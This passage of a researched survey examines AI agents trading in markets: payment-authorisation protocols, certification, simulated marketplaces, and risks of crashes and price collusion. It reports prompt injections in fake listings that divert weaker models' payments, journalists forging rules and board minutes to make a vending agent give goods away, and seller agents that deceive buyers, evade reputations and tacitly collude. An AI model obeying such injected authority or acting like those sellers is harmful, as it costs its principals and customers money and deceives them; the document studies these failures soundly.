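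The system would also exclude work such as the hotel's forecast, because it allows only contracts whose terms a program can check.

### What payment protocols record

Developers have made more progress with a narrower kind of proof, that somebody authorised a payment. More than 60 companies supported Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the companion to A2A, when it launched in 2025. In the version Google published then, the user can sign an "intent mandate" that states what the agent may buy and within what limits. A user who is present at the time of purchase instead signs a "cart mandate" for the exact goods and price. A separate record shows the card network that an agent was involved. The signatures make it hard to alter the terms later without being noticed.

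The Agentic Commerce Protocol, released the same month by OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, puts the limits into the means of payment. In Stripe's original design, the agent gives the shop a token that works only for that seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The token would fail if the shop tried to charge more or if a thief tried to use a copy elsewhere.

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase designed x402 for payments between programs, such as a few cents for a data lookup. It uses the web status code 402, which means "payment required". The seller's server answers a request with a price, and the agent's software repeats the request with a signed transfer attached, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The signature fixes the amount, the recipient and an expiry time. It does not record who the agent's principal is or what they asked for, so any limit on total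 spending has to come from the software that holds the money.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is meant to help shops tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot. The agent signs its requests with a key that Visa has on file. In the protocol's first published version, each signature applies to one shop, soon expires and shows whether the agent has come to browse or to pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which has a similar purpose, launched in Australia in January 2026. According to Reid and colleagues, it lets the merchant and the banks on both sides see that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase.

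These records help establish what the principal allowed, but they cannot show that a purchase was wise or that the agent understood the request. Suppose Ben signs a mandate to spend up to $300 on a room near public transport. The thief's fake listing advertises a room next to a station for $300. If the assistant pays because of a prompt injection, every signature will still be valid. The mandate may even hurt Ben's case, because it proves that he authorised a payment of that kind.

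A valid record can also be out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the company has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process. A fresh check just before payment or a cooling-off period would have prevented this.

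Signatures also don't determine who pays for a mistake. In *AI shops, so you don't drop*, an IBM article from around the time of the AP2 launch, McConnon quotes the company's Kate Soule asking whether a purchase by ChatGPT should count as fraud if the customer disputes it. Under Zhang and Xu's proposed rules, the provider would be responsible if its agent exceeded its authority, and the user would be responsible if he gave it fraudulent instructions. Neither rule covers the case of the thief's listing, because the agent stayed within its limits and Ben's instructions were honest.

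### Who certifies, and at what cost

Whoever grants certificates can decide who trades, so businesses have good reason to influence the certifier. A platform knows its own systems best, but it could use safety requirements to protect its own assistant or its advertising income. A government agency has less of a conflict of interest but may be too slow to keep up with new models and attacks. Zhang and Xu think the case for independent auditors under public oversight is strongest where the platform competes with the agents it would judge. They propose publishing the standards, letting rejected providers appeal and holding certifiers liable for corrupt or grossly negligent reviews. These safeguards make certifiers harder to influence, but an auditor paid by agent providers could still attract customers by being lenient.

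Letting participants vote on the standards would not solve this, because a group of weak agents could vote to lower them. Baxi also considers setting the pass mark automatically from the scores of current agents. Developers would then have a reason to train their agents for the test, and higher scores might not mean safer agents.

Tests can become outdated even if the agent stays the same. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a market with a handful of competitors. Six months later it faces dozens, which compete for the same scarce slots and have changed their strategies. A test can also reveal a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out, because the agent may behave differently when it has more to gain.

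Testing more often and allowing for error in the tests would both reduce these problems, but they would also make certification more expensive. Suppose the harm limit is 2 and a certifier's measurements have a typical error of 0.5. If the certifier wants a 95% chance that a measurement will fall under the limit, an agent's true harm can be at most about 1.2. Honest providers would have to pay for this margin, and some would fail even though they met the published limit.

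These costs weigh most heavily on small firms. If certification costs $60,000 a year, a provider that handles a million purchases a year pays six cents for each, while one that handles 2,000 pays $30. Lighter tests for low-risk tasks would help, as would a certificate that every platform had to accept. A small provider might prefer one such certificate to meeting the separate terms of four walled gardens, though it would still pay more than in an open market with no entry test. Large firms could benefit from a demanding standard, because they can afford to meet it and it keeps out competitors that cannot.

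Certifying agents individually would also miss some collusion. In an example from Reid and colleagues, several sellers' agents each learn that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises. Customers then pay more, even though every agent could have passed its test.

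## How AI agents behave in experimental markets

Whether an open market would serve Ben depends partly on how well his assistant deals with sellers it has never met. Researchers have studied this in simulated markets and in a few small trials with real goods. Most of the agents tested could complete a purchase, but fewer could choose well among many offers. Agents acting for sellers often cheated when the rules made cheating profitable.

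### Buying a meal in Magentic Marketplace

Microsoft's simulation, published in October 2025, comes closest to an open market because any customer agent can contact any business agent. Each customer wants one to three dishes or home repairs, plus one or two features such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches a directory of names and descriptions, then asks businesses about prices and features. A business agent can reply with a priced proposal, which the customer's agent accepts by paying.

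The researchers scored each purchase by

U = V · F − P,

where *P* is the price and *V* is what the purchase is worth to the customer if it meets all his requirements. *F* is 1 if it does and 0 if it misses even one. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If that average is $15, a suitable meal for $13 scores 17, while an $11 meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating scores −11. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores.

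The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. All of them came out in 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

Under ideal search, the directory gave each assistant the three best matches, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Under ordinary search, the assistant had to write its own query and received pages of ten results that matched on menu items. Welfare fell, but the commercial models still did better than either picking at random among businesses with the right items or picking the cheapest of them without asking about features. This supports Rothschild and colleagues' argument that agents can learn things in conversation that a listing leaves out. Welfare fell further with the open models, and one of them, Qwen3-14b,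 sometimes stopped before paying or bought far too much.

However, ideal search is not a neutral condition, because somebody would have to run a directory that reliably finds the three best matches, and its owner could sell places in it.

### More options and worse purchases

In Microsoft's tests, welfare fell when the directory returned more results, whereas the case for open markets assumes that an assistant gains from reaching more businesses. When the number of results rose from three to a hundred, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 in the larger restaurant market. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made its result worse.

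Most assistants contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. The researchers suspect that long lists led assistants into conversations with unsuitable businesses, which added to the text the model had to keep track of and made the first proposals to arrive more likely to be poor.

They doubt the problem is inherent in agent markets. An assistant could use an ordinary program to discard restaurants without outdoor seating before the model reads anything. But until assistants do this well, the million possible pairings in an open market are worth less than they seem.

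### False claims and fast replies

The researchers also let some businesses lie in their descriptions. They tried five tactics:

- false credentials, such as a listing in the Michelin guide
- false popularity, such as 50,000 satisfied customers
- fear, such as a warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants
- a basic prompt injection telling agents always to choose this business
- a stronger injection, presented as an emergency, claiming that health inspectors had closed a rival and that the FBI was investigating others

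Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two of the open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injections often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. A thief on the open web could therefore use a single listing to steal from the weaker assistants, even if the stronger ones resisted it.

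Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which won 60% to 100% of the time, while the third rarely won. Microsoft's team describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The smallest gap was GPT-4.1's in the home-repair market, where the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage.

The test does not fully support the comparison with quality. A related experiment on the order of search results used three identical businesses, and the researchers mention no difference in quality between the proposals in this one. If the proposals were equally good, an assistant lost nothing by accepting the first. The result is good evidence that assistants stopped comparing proposals. They would presumably miss a better one that came second, but the test did not measure how much they would lose by doing so.

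The bias could still help a fraudster. The real hotel has to check which rooms are free before it replies to Ben's assistant, but the fraudster has none to check, so his fake offer can arrive first.

### Sellers with a reputation to lose

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market to study how sellers behave. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose whether to make good or poor products and could advertise either kind as good. The market fixed the prices, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. They then gave the seller a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

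| What the seller does | Seller's profit per item | Buyer's gain per item |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product as good | $4 | $4 |
| Sells a poor product as poor | $1 | $1 |
| Sells a poor product as good | $6 | −$4 |

The researchers asked the sellers about five weaknesses of reputation systems. Every seller chose to cheat if the current round were the last, when a bad rating could no longer matter. In 63.4% of answers, sellers chose to escape bad reviews by re-entering under a new identity. They chose to exploit the opening period, when nobody has a record, in 43.4% of answers, and the delay before new ratings appear in 16.2%. In 23.2% of answers, sellers were willing to cut prices to build a reputation quickly, perhaps to exploit it later.

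These percentages come from answers to interview questions with two options, and some of the questions were leading. For every seller, the question about re-entry included the claim that the seller had many bad reviews because of its past fraud, whether or not this was true. The question about cutting prices described something sellers in this market could not do.

The sellers' actions are better evidence. They changed identity about 10.6 times per run, or roughly once per seller, and 26.2% of the items they listed were poor products advertised as good. In a separate set of reputation-only runs, such counterfeits made up about 13% of sales. Nobody told the sellers to cheat, but their instructions said that profit was their only objective and that they could advertise any quality they liked.

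The experiment is a weak test of reputation because bad ratings did not reduce sellers' sales. Buyers had far more money than they needed and bought every item on sale. A seller could therefore make $54 a round by passing off nine poor products as good, or $16 by honestly selling four good ones. The sellers were more honest than these incentives encouraged them to be. Ratings might have deterred more dishonesty if buyers had been choosier.

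Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with an $8 deposit, called a warrant. A deceived buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, cheating under a warrant earns less than honesty when

6 − 8*p* < 4,

which means when *p* is above one in four. Counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' gains nearly doubled, from $776 to $1,485.

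However, the published totals imply that no buyer ever collected a deposit. Sellers made $84 from the 14 remaining counterfeits, or $6 each, which is exactly what a seller earns on a counterfeit when there is no penalty. Warrants were optional, and a seller that cared only about profit would have left them off its false listings, since those sold anyway. The sellers seem to have become more honest because their instructions described a penalty, without ever paying one. Agents that learned from experience might discover that they could avoid the penalty by leaving warrants off their false listings.

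The warrants also helped less when the researchers posted a price-war alert in the sellers' chat. Sellers then passed off 8.0 counterfeits per run, compared with 9.8 under reputation alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counterfeits stayed at or near zero when the alert was about higher platform fees or a large loan payment due within a week.

### When the seller decides what the buyer needs

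Ratings are even less useful when a buyer cannot judge the service afterwards. A driver whose car rattles does not know whether it needs a new part or a tightened bolt, and may never find out which repair the mechanic made. Economists call such services credence goods. Other examples are tax advice and medical treatment, both of which AI agents could plausibly provide.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated this kind of market with GPT-5.1. Four sellers set prices, and each of four buyers could approach one of them or stay out and receive $1.60. Each buyer was equally likely to have a minor or a serious problem, and a cure was worth $10. A cheap treatment cost the seller $2 and cured only minor problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and cured both. Sellers could provide too little treatment, provide too much, or charge for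 the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

In single-round markets with no rules, buyers stayed away and the market collapsed. Liability, which here meant that a seller had to cure the buyer's problem, brought every buyer in. Sellers still overcharged when they could, which moved money from buyers to sellers but left no one uncured. Erlei and Meub tested liability only in single-round markets. Their simulation also enforced it perfectly, whereas a real customer may be unable to prove that a tax adviser was negligent.

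In 16-round markets, sellers cut their prices and most buyers soon took part, but the fraud continued. The sellers' instructions made the biggest difference. The table shows the share of serious problems that received only the cheap treatment. Its figures for people come from a 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with nearly the same rules. "Reputation" means that buyers could recognise a seller they had used before. "Visible treatment" means that buyers could see which treatment they received, so sellers could charge only for that one.

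| Sellers | No rules | Reputation | Visible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% |
| AI, no stated objective | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| AI, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| AI, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| AI, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% |

Making the treatment visible should have helped buyers, because they could then work out which treatment the seller had an incentive to give. If the cheap treatment sells for $3 and the expensive one for $7, the seller makes $1 on either and has no reason to give the wrong one. If the expensive one sells for $5, the seller loses money on it and will always give the cheap one. The AI buyers focused on how low the prices were and largely ignored the seller's incentives. When sellers maximised their own payoff and buyers could recognise them, the four buyers together earned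 $55 over 16 rounds, compared with the $102 they would have earned by staying out of the market.

Erlei and Meub also report that reputation raised total income with default sellers, from $234 to $322, and lowered it with self-interested ones. This reversal may have little to do with reputation. Both kinds of seller almost always gave the cheap treatment, so about half of all problems should have been cured. The share actually cured, *s*, can be recovered from the published averages. For default sellers with reputation, 87.5% of buyers traded, at an average price of $4.63, and buyers earned $2.87 a round on average, so

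2.87 = 0.875 · (10*s* − 4.63) + 0.125 · 1.60,

which makes *s* about 77%. Without reputation, it was about 63%. For self-interested sellers, the figures were 48% with reputation and 69% without. The likeliest explanation is that buyers happened to have more minor problems in some conditions than in others. The fraud rates do not depend on this because they count only serious problems, but the comparisons of income are unreliable.

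A business might not want to give its agent generous instructions. Sellers told to maximise the joint payoff set their prices so low that the four together lost about $60 over the 16 rounds. Fair-minded sellers did better than self-interested ones when treatments were visible, each earning $0.85 a round without reputation, compared with $0.54. But all four sellers in a market had the same instructions, so the experiment did not test whether a fair seller could survive against selfish rivals. Ben's assistant also cannot see a stranger's agent's instructions.

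Sales were also concentrated among few AI sellers. In a typical round without rules, a default seller that attracted any buyers served about three of the four, compared with about one and a half in the experiment with people.

### Stronger and weaker bargainers

Anthropic ran four versions of its office market at once. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest.

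People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller obtained $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05, so being represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, cost a person about an eighth of the price on each deal. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

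The people who lost out mostly did not notice. They rated the fairness of Haiku's and Opus's deals almost identically, at about 4 (even-handed) on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no reliable effect on its prices, so people with a weak agent could not make up for it with tougher instructions.

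Participants exchanged goods in only one version of the experiment, and every agent in it ran on Opus, so the evidence on unequal agents comes from deals that nobody carried out. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered, and one asked his agent to be nice. Strangers with stronger agents might press their advantage harder. Auction rules can reduce the disadvantage of having a weak agent, but they suit a compute slot better than an old bike whose condition the buyer and seller have to discuss.

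### A shop with real customers

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic also put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine business in its office, working with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents. The agent, called Claudius, could search the web, set prices and chat with customers. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

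Claudius lost money at first. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value. In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including software for keeping track of customers. The business became profitable and expanded to New York and London. Because the models and the tools changed together, it is hard to say which helped more. Anthropic concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was still wide.

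Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* demonstrated that gap when they tried a machine in their newsroom. According to FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), one journalist told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and had to stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. Another journalist forged a document saying the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the staff, along with minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the newspaper's account, reprinted by To Vima, Claudius passed this on to a second agent, which acted as chief executive. The second agent resisted at first but then accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything was free again.

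The journalists claimed an authority they did not have, which neither agent could reliably check, so they did not need a technical attack. Adding a second agent as a supervisor did not help because it relied on the same forged papers. A hotel could prevent this particular loss by having an ordinary program reject any price below a minimum, regardless of what the agent had concluded.

### Failures that better models could cure

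Some of these failures come mainly from the model. In Microsoft's market, the same prompt injection that took all of GPT-4o's payments had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better models should also handle long lists of restaurants more reliably and learn to compare a seller's margins. But a model that does well in one respect can do poorly in another. Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to manipulate, yet in some tests it accepted the first proposal every time.

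Other failures come from the market's rules, and better models could make these failures worse. Lei and colleagues' sellers did not take most of the profit they could have made by cheating. A more capable agent with the same instructions might take it, unless its training had made it honest. Even a clever buyer cannot tell from a seller's messages whether a car really needs a new part. The buyer needs either a seller who must pay for a bad repair or a second opinion from someone with nothing to gain. Unequal bargaining may also persist even if every model improves, because it depends on the difference between the two agents.

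Either users or market operators could counter agents' preference for the first proposal. Ben could tell his assistant to wait for five offers. A market operator could instead hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together, which would also protect people who didn't think to give that instruction. On the open web, nobody can impose such a delay on everyone.

Few of these rules require a controlled environment, though. Two strangers can agree to put a deposit in escrow, and a court can hold a business liable for its agent wherever the deal took place. Preventing an agent from returning under a new name is harder without shared control of identities, because one seller can refuse to deal with an unknown agent but can't stop others from dealing with it. The experiments therefore support deposits, liability and lasting identities more strongly than they support letting one owner decide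 who may trade.

For now, agents seem reliable enough to search and ask questions in an open market, as long as someone checks the result. The evidence does not support letting them spend large sums with strangers unsupervised. Microsoft's researchers similarly favour keeping people in control of high-stakes purchases.

### What a testbed leaves out

Simulations leave out much of what restrains or tempts real traders. In Lei and colleagues' market, nobody could sue a dishonest seller and no seller had an owner with a brand to protect, so fraud may have been more common than it would be in a real market. Microsoft's experiment may err in the other direction, because its businesses did not change their tactics after a failed attack, while a real thief can keep rewriting his listing until it works. Erlei and Meub told their agents to act as participants in an experiment, and the agents might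 behave differently if they took the money to be real.

Using the same model for buyers and sellers also hides problems that arise when one agent is stronger than the other. GPT-4o agents traded only with each other, as did GPT-5.1 agents. In an open market, a buyer's cheap assistant might face a seller's much stronger agent that had practised on millions of customers. Lei and colleagues also ran each condition only five times, so their averages are rough.

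Supporters of open markets and of controlled ones can cite the same results. Magentic Marketplace let every agent talk to every other, and some assistants came close to the best possible outcome, which supports openness. But they did so only when the directory gave them the best matches, and weak assistants paid agents that lied, which supports screening. The simulation also runs on a central server that registers every agent and processes every payment, so it is a controlled environment with open entry, and its successes may owe something to that control. Advocates of conditional access could cite the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o as a reason to test an assistant's resistance to manipulation before it may spend money.

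None of these experiments varied who could enter the market. Lei and colleagues changed the penalties, Erlei and Meub changed the rules and the sellers' instructions, and Microsoft changed the search results. A direct test would place the same agents and fraudsters in two markets, one open to everyone and one with a gatekeeper. The comparison would have to include both the money lost to fraud in the open market and the good deals missed in the other because the gatekeeper turned away honest sellers.

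## Whether failures would spread to the wider economy

Most of the experimental markets had no link to the human economy, so their failures didn't harm outsiders. In a permeable market, which does have such a link, a failure among agents could also hurt people who have never used one. Advocates of controlled environments often cite 6 May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. The Bank of England warned in 2026 that AI agents could set off a market meltdown, as Wang and Saxena report in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). Sellers' agents could also do less dramatic harm by raising prices slightly for everyone.

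### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

That September, the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the crash. Prices had already fallen on the day of the crash amid worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

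High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts. They prefer not to hold much for long, so they soon sold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume even though few buyers were keeping the contracts, and the program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. In one 14-second stretch, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

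At 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares, because many firms had paused their systems or withdrawn their offers. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. At its lowest point the market was down about 9% and had lost nearly $1 trillion in value, but most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices.

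Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied transaction records from the futures market and found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour when prices collapsed. They did not start the crash, but their usual rapid selling added to the pressure when buyers were scarce. This weakens the case for preventing crashes by certifying agents individually, because an agent's normal behaviour can make a crash worse.

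The crash spread from futures to shares within minutes, but it did not cause a recession or a banking crisis. It is good evidence that automated traders can disrupt a connected financial market, but much weaker evidence that they can bring down the wider economy.

### How shopping differs from share trading

A similar feedback loop could develop among shopping agents. If a hundred assistants each ask the same twenty hotels about a room, each hotel's agent might mistake the enquiries for a hundred guests and raise its price, although most of the assistants will book elsewhere. The selling program in 2010 similarly mistook high volume for a sign that the market could absorb more sales.

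Shoppers rarely hold anything they can sell in a panic. An assistant booking one hotel room for a traveller has no stock of rooms to sell if the price drops. Goods also move more slowly than orders, so if assistants place thousands of mistaken orders in a minute, the shop usually has hours to notice before it sends anything out.

Borrowing is another important difference between shares and household goods. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares may have to sell when the price falls, which pushes it down further, but nobody has to sell a kettle because kettles have become cheaper. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, when each agent had to sell automatically once it had lost 3%, 400 of 450 price shocks turned into collapses of more than half the price.

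Purchases are also easier to undo. A customer can often return goods or dispute a card payment. Wang and Saxena point out that payment systems apply transaction limits and fraud checks outside the model. These still apply when an agent has been tricked. Transfers in digital currency, such as those x402 supports, are harder to reverse.

The comparison with 2010 fits much better when agents manage savings. Robinhood, an American broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. Assistants could also move deposits to whichever bank pays the most interest. Banks lend out much of their deposits for years at a time, so even a sound bank could run short of cash if many assistants moved their users' money on the same afternoon.

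### Agents that make the same mistake

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put numbers on Hadfield and Koh's warning that similar agents may all be wrong at once. If *N* traders each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not.

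Researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's decisions that the gap between price and true value did not explain. This part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model and an average covariance of 0.010 between pairs of models. Its average across ten such models would therefore have a variance of about 0.011, compared with about 0.002 if the models were independent. More capable models made more similar decisions, but models from the same company were not detectably more alike than others. The comparison used 21 pairs from only seven models, so the link with capability needs a larger test.

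Agreement among agents can also make prices more accurate. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then showed every agent the same eight comments, which falsely claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

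Wang and Saxena studied how many agents it would take to cause a crash. They asked three recent models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google what to do with 300 shares after an unsourced headline about an investigation. The DeepSeek and Google models chose to sell every time, and OpenAI's chose to sell in 77% of cases. When they sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares. Wang and Saxena then used these answers to drive agents in a simulated market, counting a fall of at least 5% as a crash.

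The headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% with 200. Those 200 agents held only 60,000 shares, while selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes in the same market lowered the price by 2.6%. The agents did more damage because all their orders arrived within four minutes.

Mixing the three models hardly helped, since 200 agents still caused a crash in 92% of runs. Spreading out their decisions helped more. With 400 agents, a crash occurred in every run when they shared one schedule, but in 13% of runs when each traded at its own interval of one to ten minutes. Even at varied intervals, 600 agents caused a crash in 97% of runs. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

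These numbers come from a simulation of a thinly traded share that every agent owns. The simulation also includes traders who always buy when the price is below a fixed true value, so recovery is largely built in. It can show how a crash might start, but not whether it would cause lasting harm.

Counting the models in use can overstate a market's diversity. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, put five agents from each of three small open models into a market and changed only the wording of a company announcement. When an announcement of layoffs included an explanation, one model's share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and the agents as a group went from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buy orders than sell orders. In another case, the wording changed which models traded but barely affected the balance of orders, because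 the models' responses offset each other.

Some evidence points the other way. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes agents that all used the same model and traded with real money. They showed signs of herding, yet 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it. Different instructions and existing holdings were enough to produce disagreement. However, a period with one buyer and fifty sellers would also count, so the figure doesn't show that the two sides were balanced.

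*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models herded less than financial professionals. The models followed their own private information 61% to 97% of the time, and the professionals 46% to 51%. This is reassuring about the risk of agents copying a crowd, but agents that read the same false headline can still all reach the same wrong conclusion without copying each other.

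### Buyers who all switch at once

A small price difference may be enough to make shopping agents act together, even without false news. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical market, such as energy retail, in which one seller cuts its price slightly and a large number of agents switch to it. The surge in demand leads that seller to raise its price, so the agents move to the next-cheapest seller, which then raises its price too.

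In a hypothetical example, sellers A and B start at $10.00 and $10.20. Every agent buys from whichever seller is cheaper, and that seller then raises its price by 5%.

| Round | A's price | B's price | Agents choose | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.20 | A | A: $10.50 |
| 2 | $10.50 | $10.20 | B | B: $10.71 |
| 3 | $10.50 | $10.71 | A | A: $11.03 |
| 4 | $11.03 | $10.71 | B | B: $11.25 |

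After four rounds, both prices are about 10% higher even though nobody's costs have changed. A is the cheaper seller again, so the cycle can continue. Each seller also alternates between having every customer and having none, which would make it hard to hire staff or buy stock.

Now suppose the agents start with A and switch only for a saving of more than 5%. When A raises its price to $10.50, the agents all stay, because moving to B would save only 30 cents, or 2.9%. If A raised its price only because of the sudden surge, the cycle ends there. Customers pay 30 cents more than they need to, but both sellers can plan.

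If A raises its price whenever it has all the customers, the rule does much less. It cuts the number of mass switches from three to one but doesn't save anyone money. A raises its price to $11.03 in the second round, and the agents leave because B is 7.5% cheaper. B then raises its price twice, to $10.71 and $11.25. Both sellers end up with the same prices as before, and a customer who buys once a round still pays $41.41 in total.

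Real sellers might behave more sensibly. A seller that lost all its customers after every price increase would have good reason to hold its price, and normal competition would resume. Fixed-term contracts would slow customers' switching. Reid and colleagues also suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction, which someone would have to impose on every agent in the market.

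### Sellers that keep prices high

Sellers' agents could also keep prices high through tacit collusion. Without any agreement, each seller avoids cutting its price because it expects the others to cut theirs in response.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied pricing programs that used Q-learning, which means they tried different actions and learned which ones paid best in each situation. Two such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price alone. When one program undercut the other, its rival lowered its prices for a while, and then both returned to the high price.

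Later researchers questioned whether such prices always reflect a threat of retaliation. As Lee recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), some found that programs can get stuck at high prices because they have not experimented enough, and others attributed the high prices to the structure of the learning rule. Businesses are also less likely to use Q-learning because it needs long training and competitors can easily exploit it.

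Language models avoid the training problem. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 sellers in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each received recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The prompt that repeated the importance of profit brought the sellers close to monopoly profits. The other prompt, which mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, led to lower prices than the profit prompt did.

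To find out why, Fish and colleagues replaced some agents' notes with a warning against starting a price war, and those agents then charged substantially more. Trying to avoid a price war can therefore raise prices, but it may not be the main cause, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned one. An updated version of the study reports similar results with the much newer GPT-5.2.

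Real sellers differ more than these two did. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, mostly using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents had instructions to care about long-run profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
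| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Adding a seller can change the benchmark, so the figure for three sellers does not necessarily mean that they colluded more successfully than two. In Lee's market, for example, going from two sellers to four lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price from 1.93 to 2.05. The wider gap leaves more room for collusion, but each seller also has more reason to cheat. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while three rivals charge the monopoly price increases its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

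Lee tested four sellers using the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning turned down as far as possible. He measured how much of the extra profit available to a monopoly the sellers captured:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Markets with four Claude sellers captured 79%, the same as if all four had charged about 1.78, a third more than the competitive price. Markets with four Gemini sellers captured 72%, and DeepSeek markets captured 24%. GPT markets captured none, but only because the sellers set prices above even the monopoly level and lost too many sales, so their customers were hardly better off.

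These results make the number of sellers look like a weaker safeguard than Keppo and colleagues' figures suggest. Having sellers use different models is not a reliable safeguard either. Markets with Gemini sellers tended to be more collusive than the single-model markets Lee compared them with, because Gemini opened with the highest prices. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini also earned the least of the three models that colluded, because the others charged slightly less and took its customers. A regulator who punished whichever seller raised its price first could therefore miss the sellers that gained most.

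Collusion appears when sellers choose quantities too. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level.

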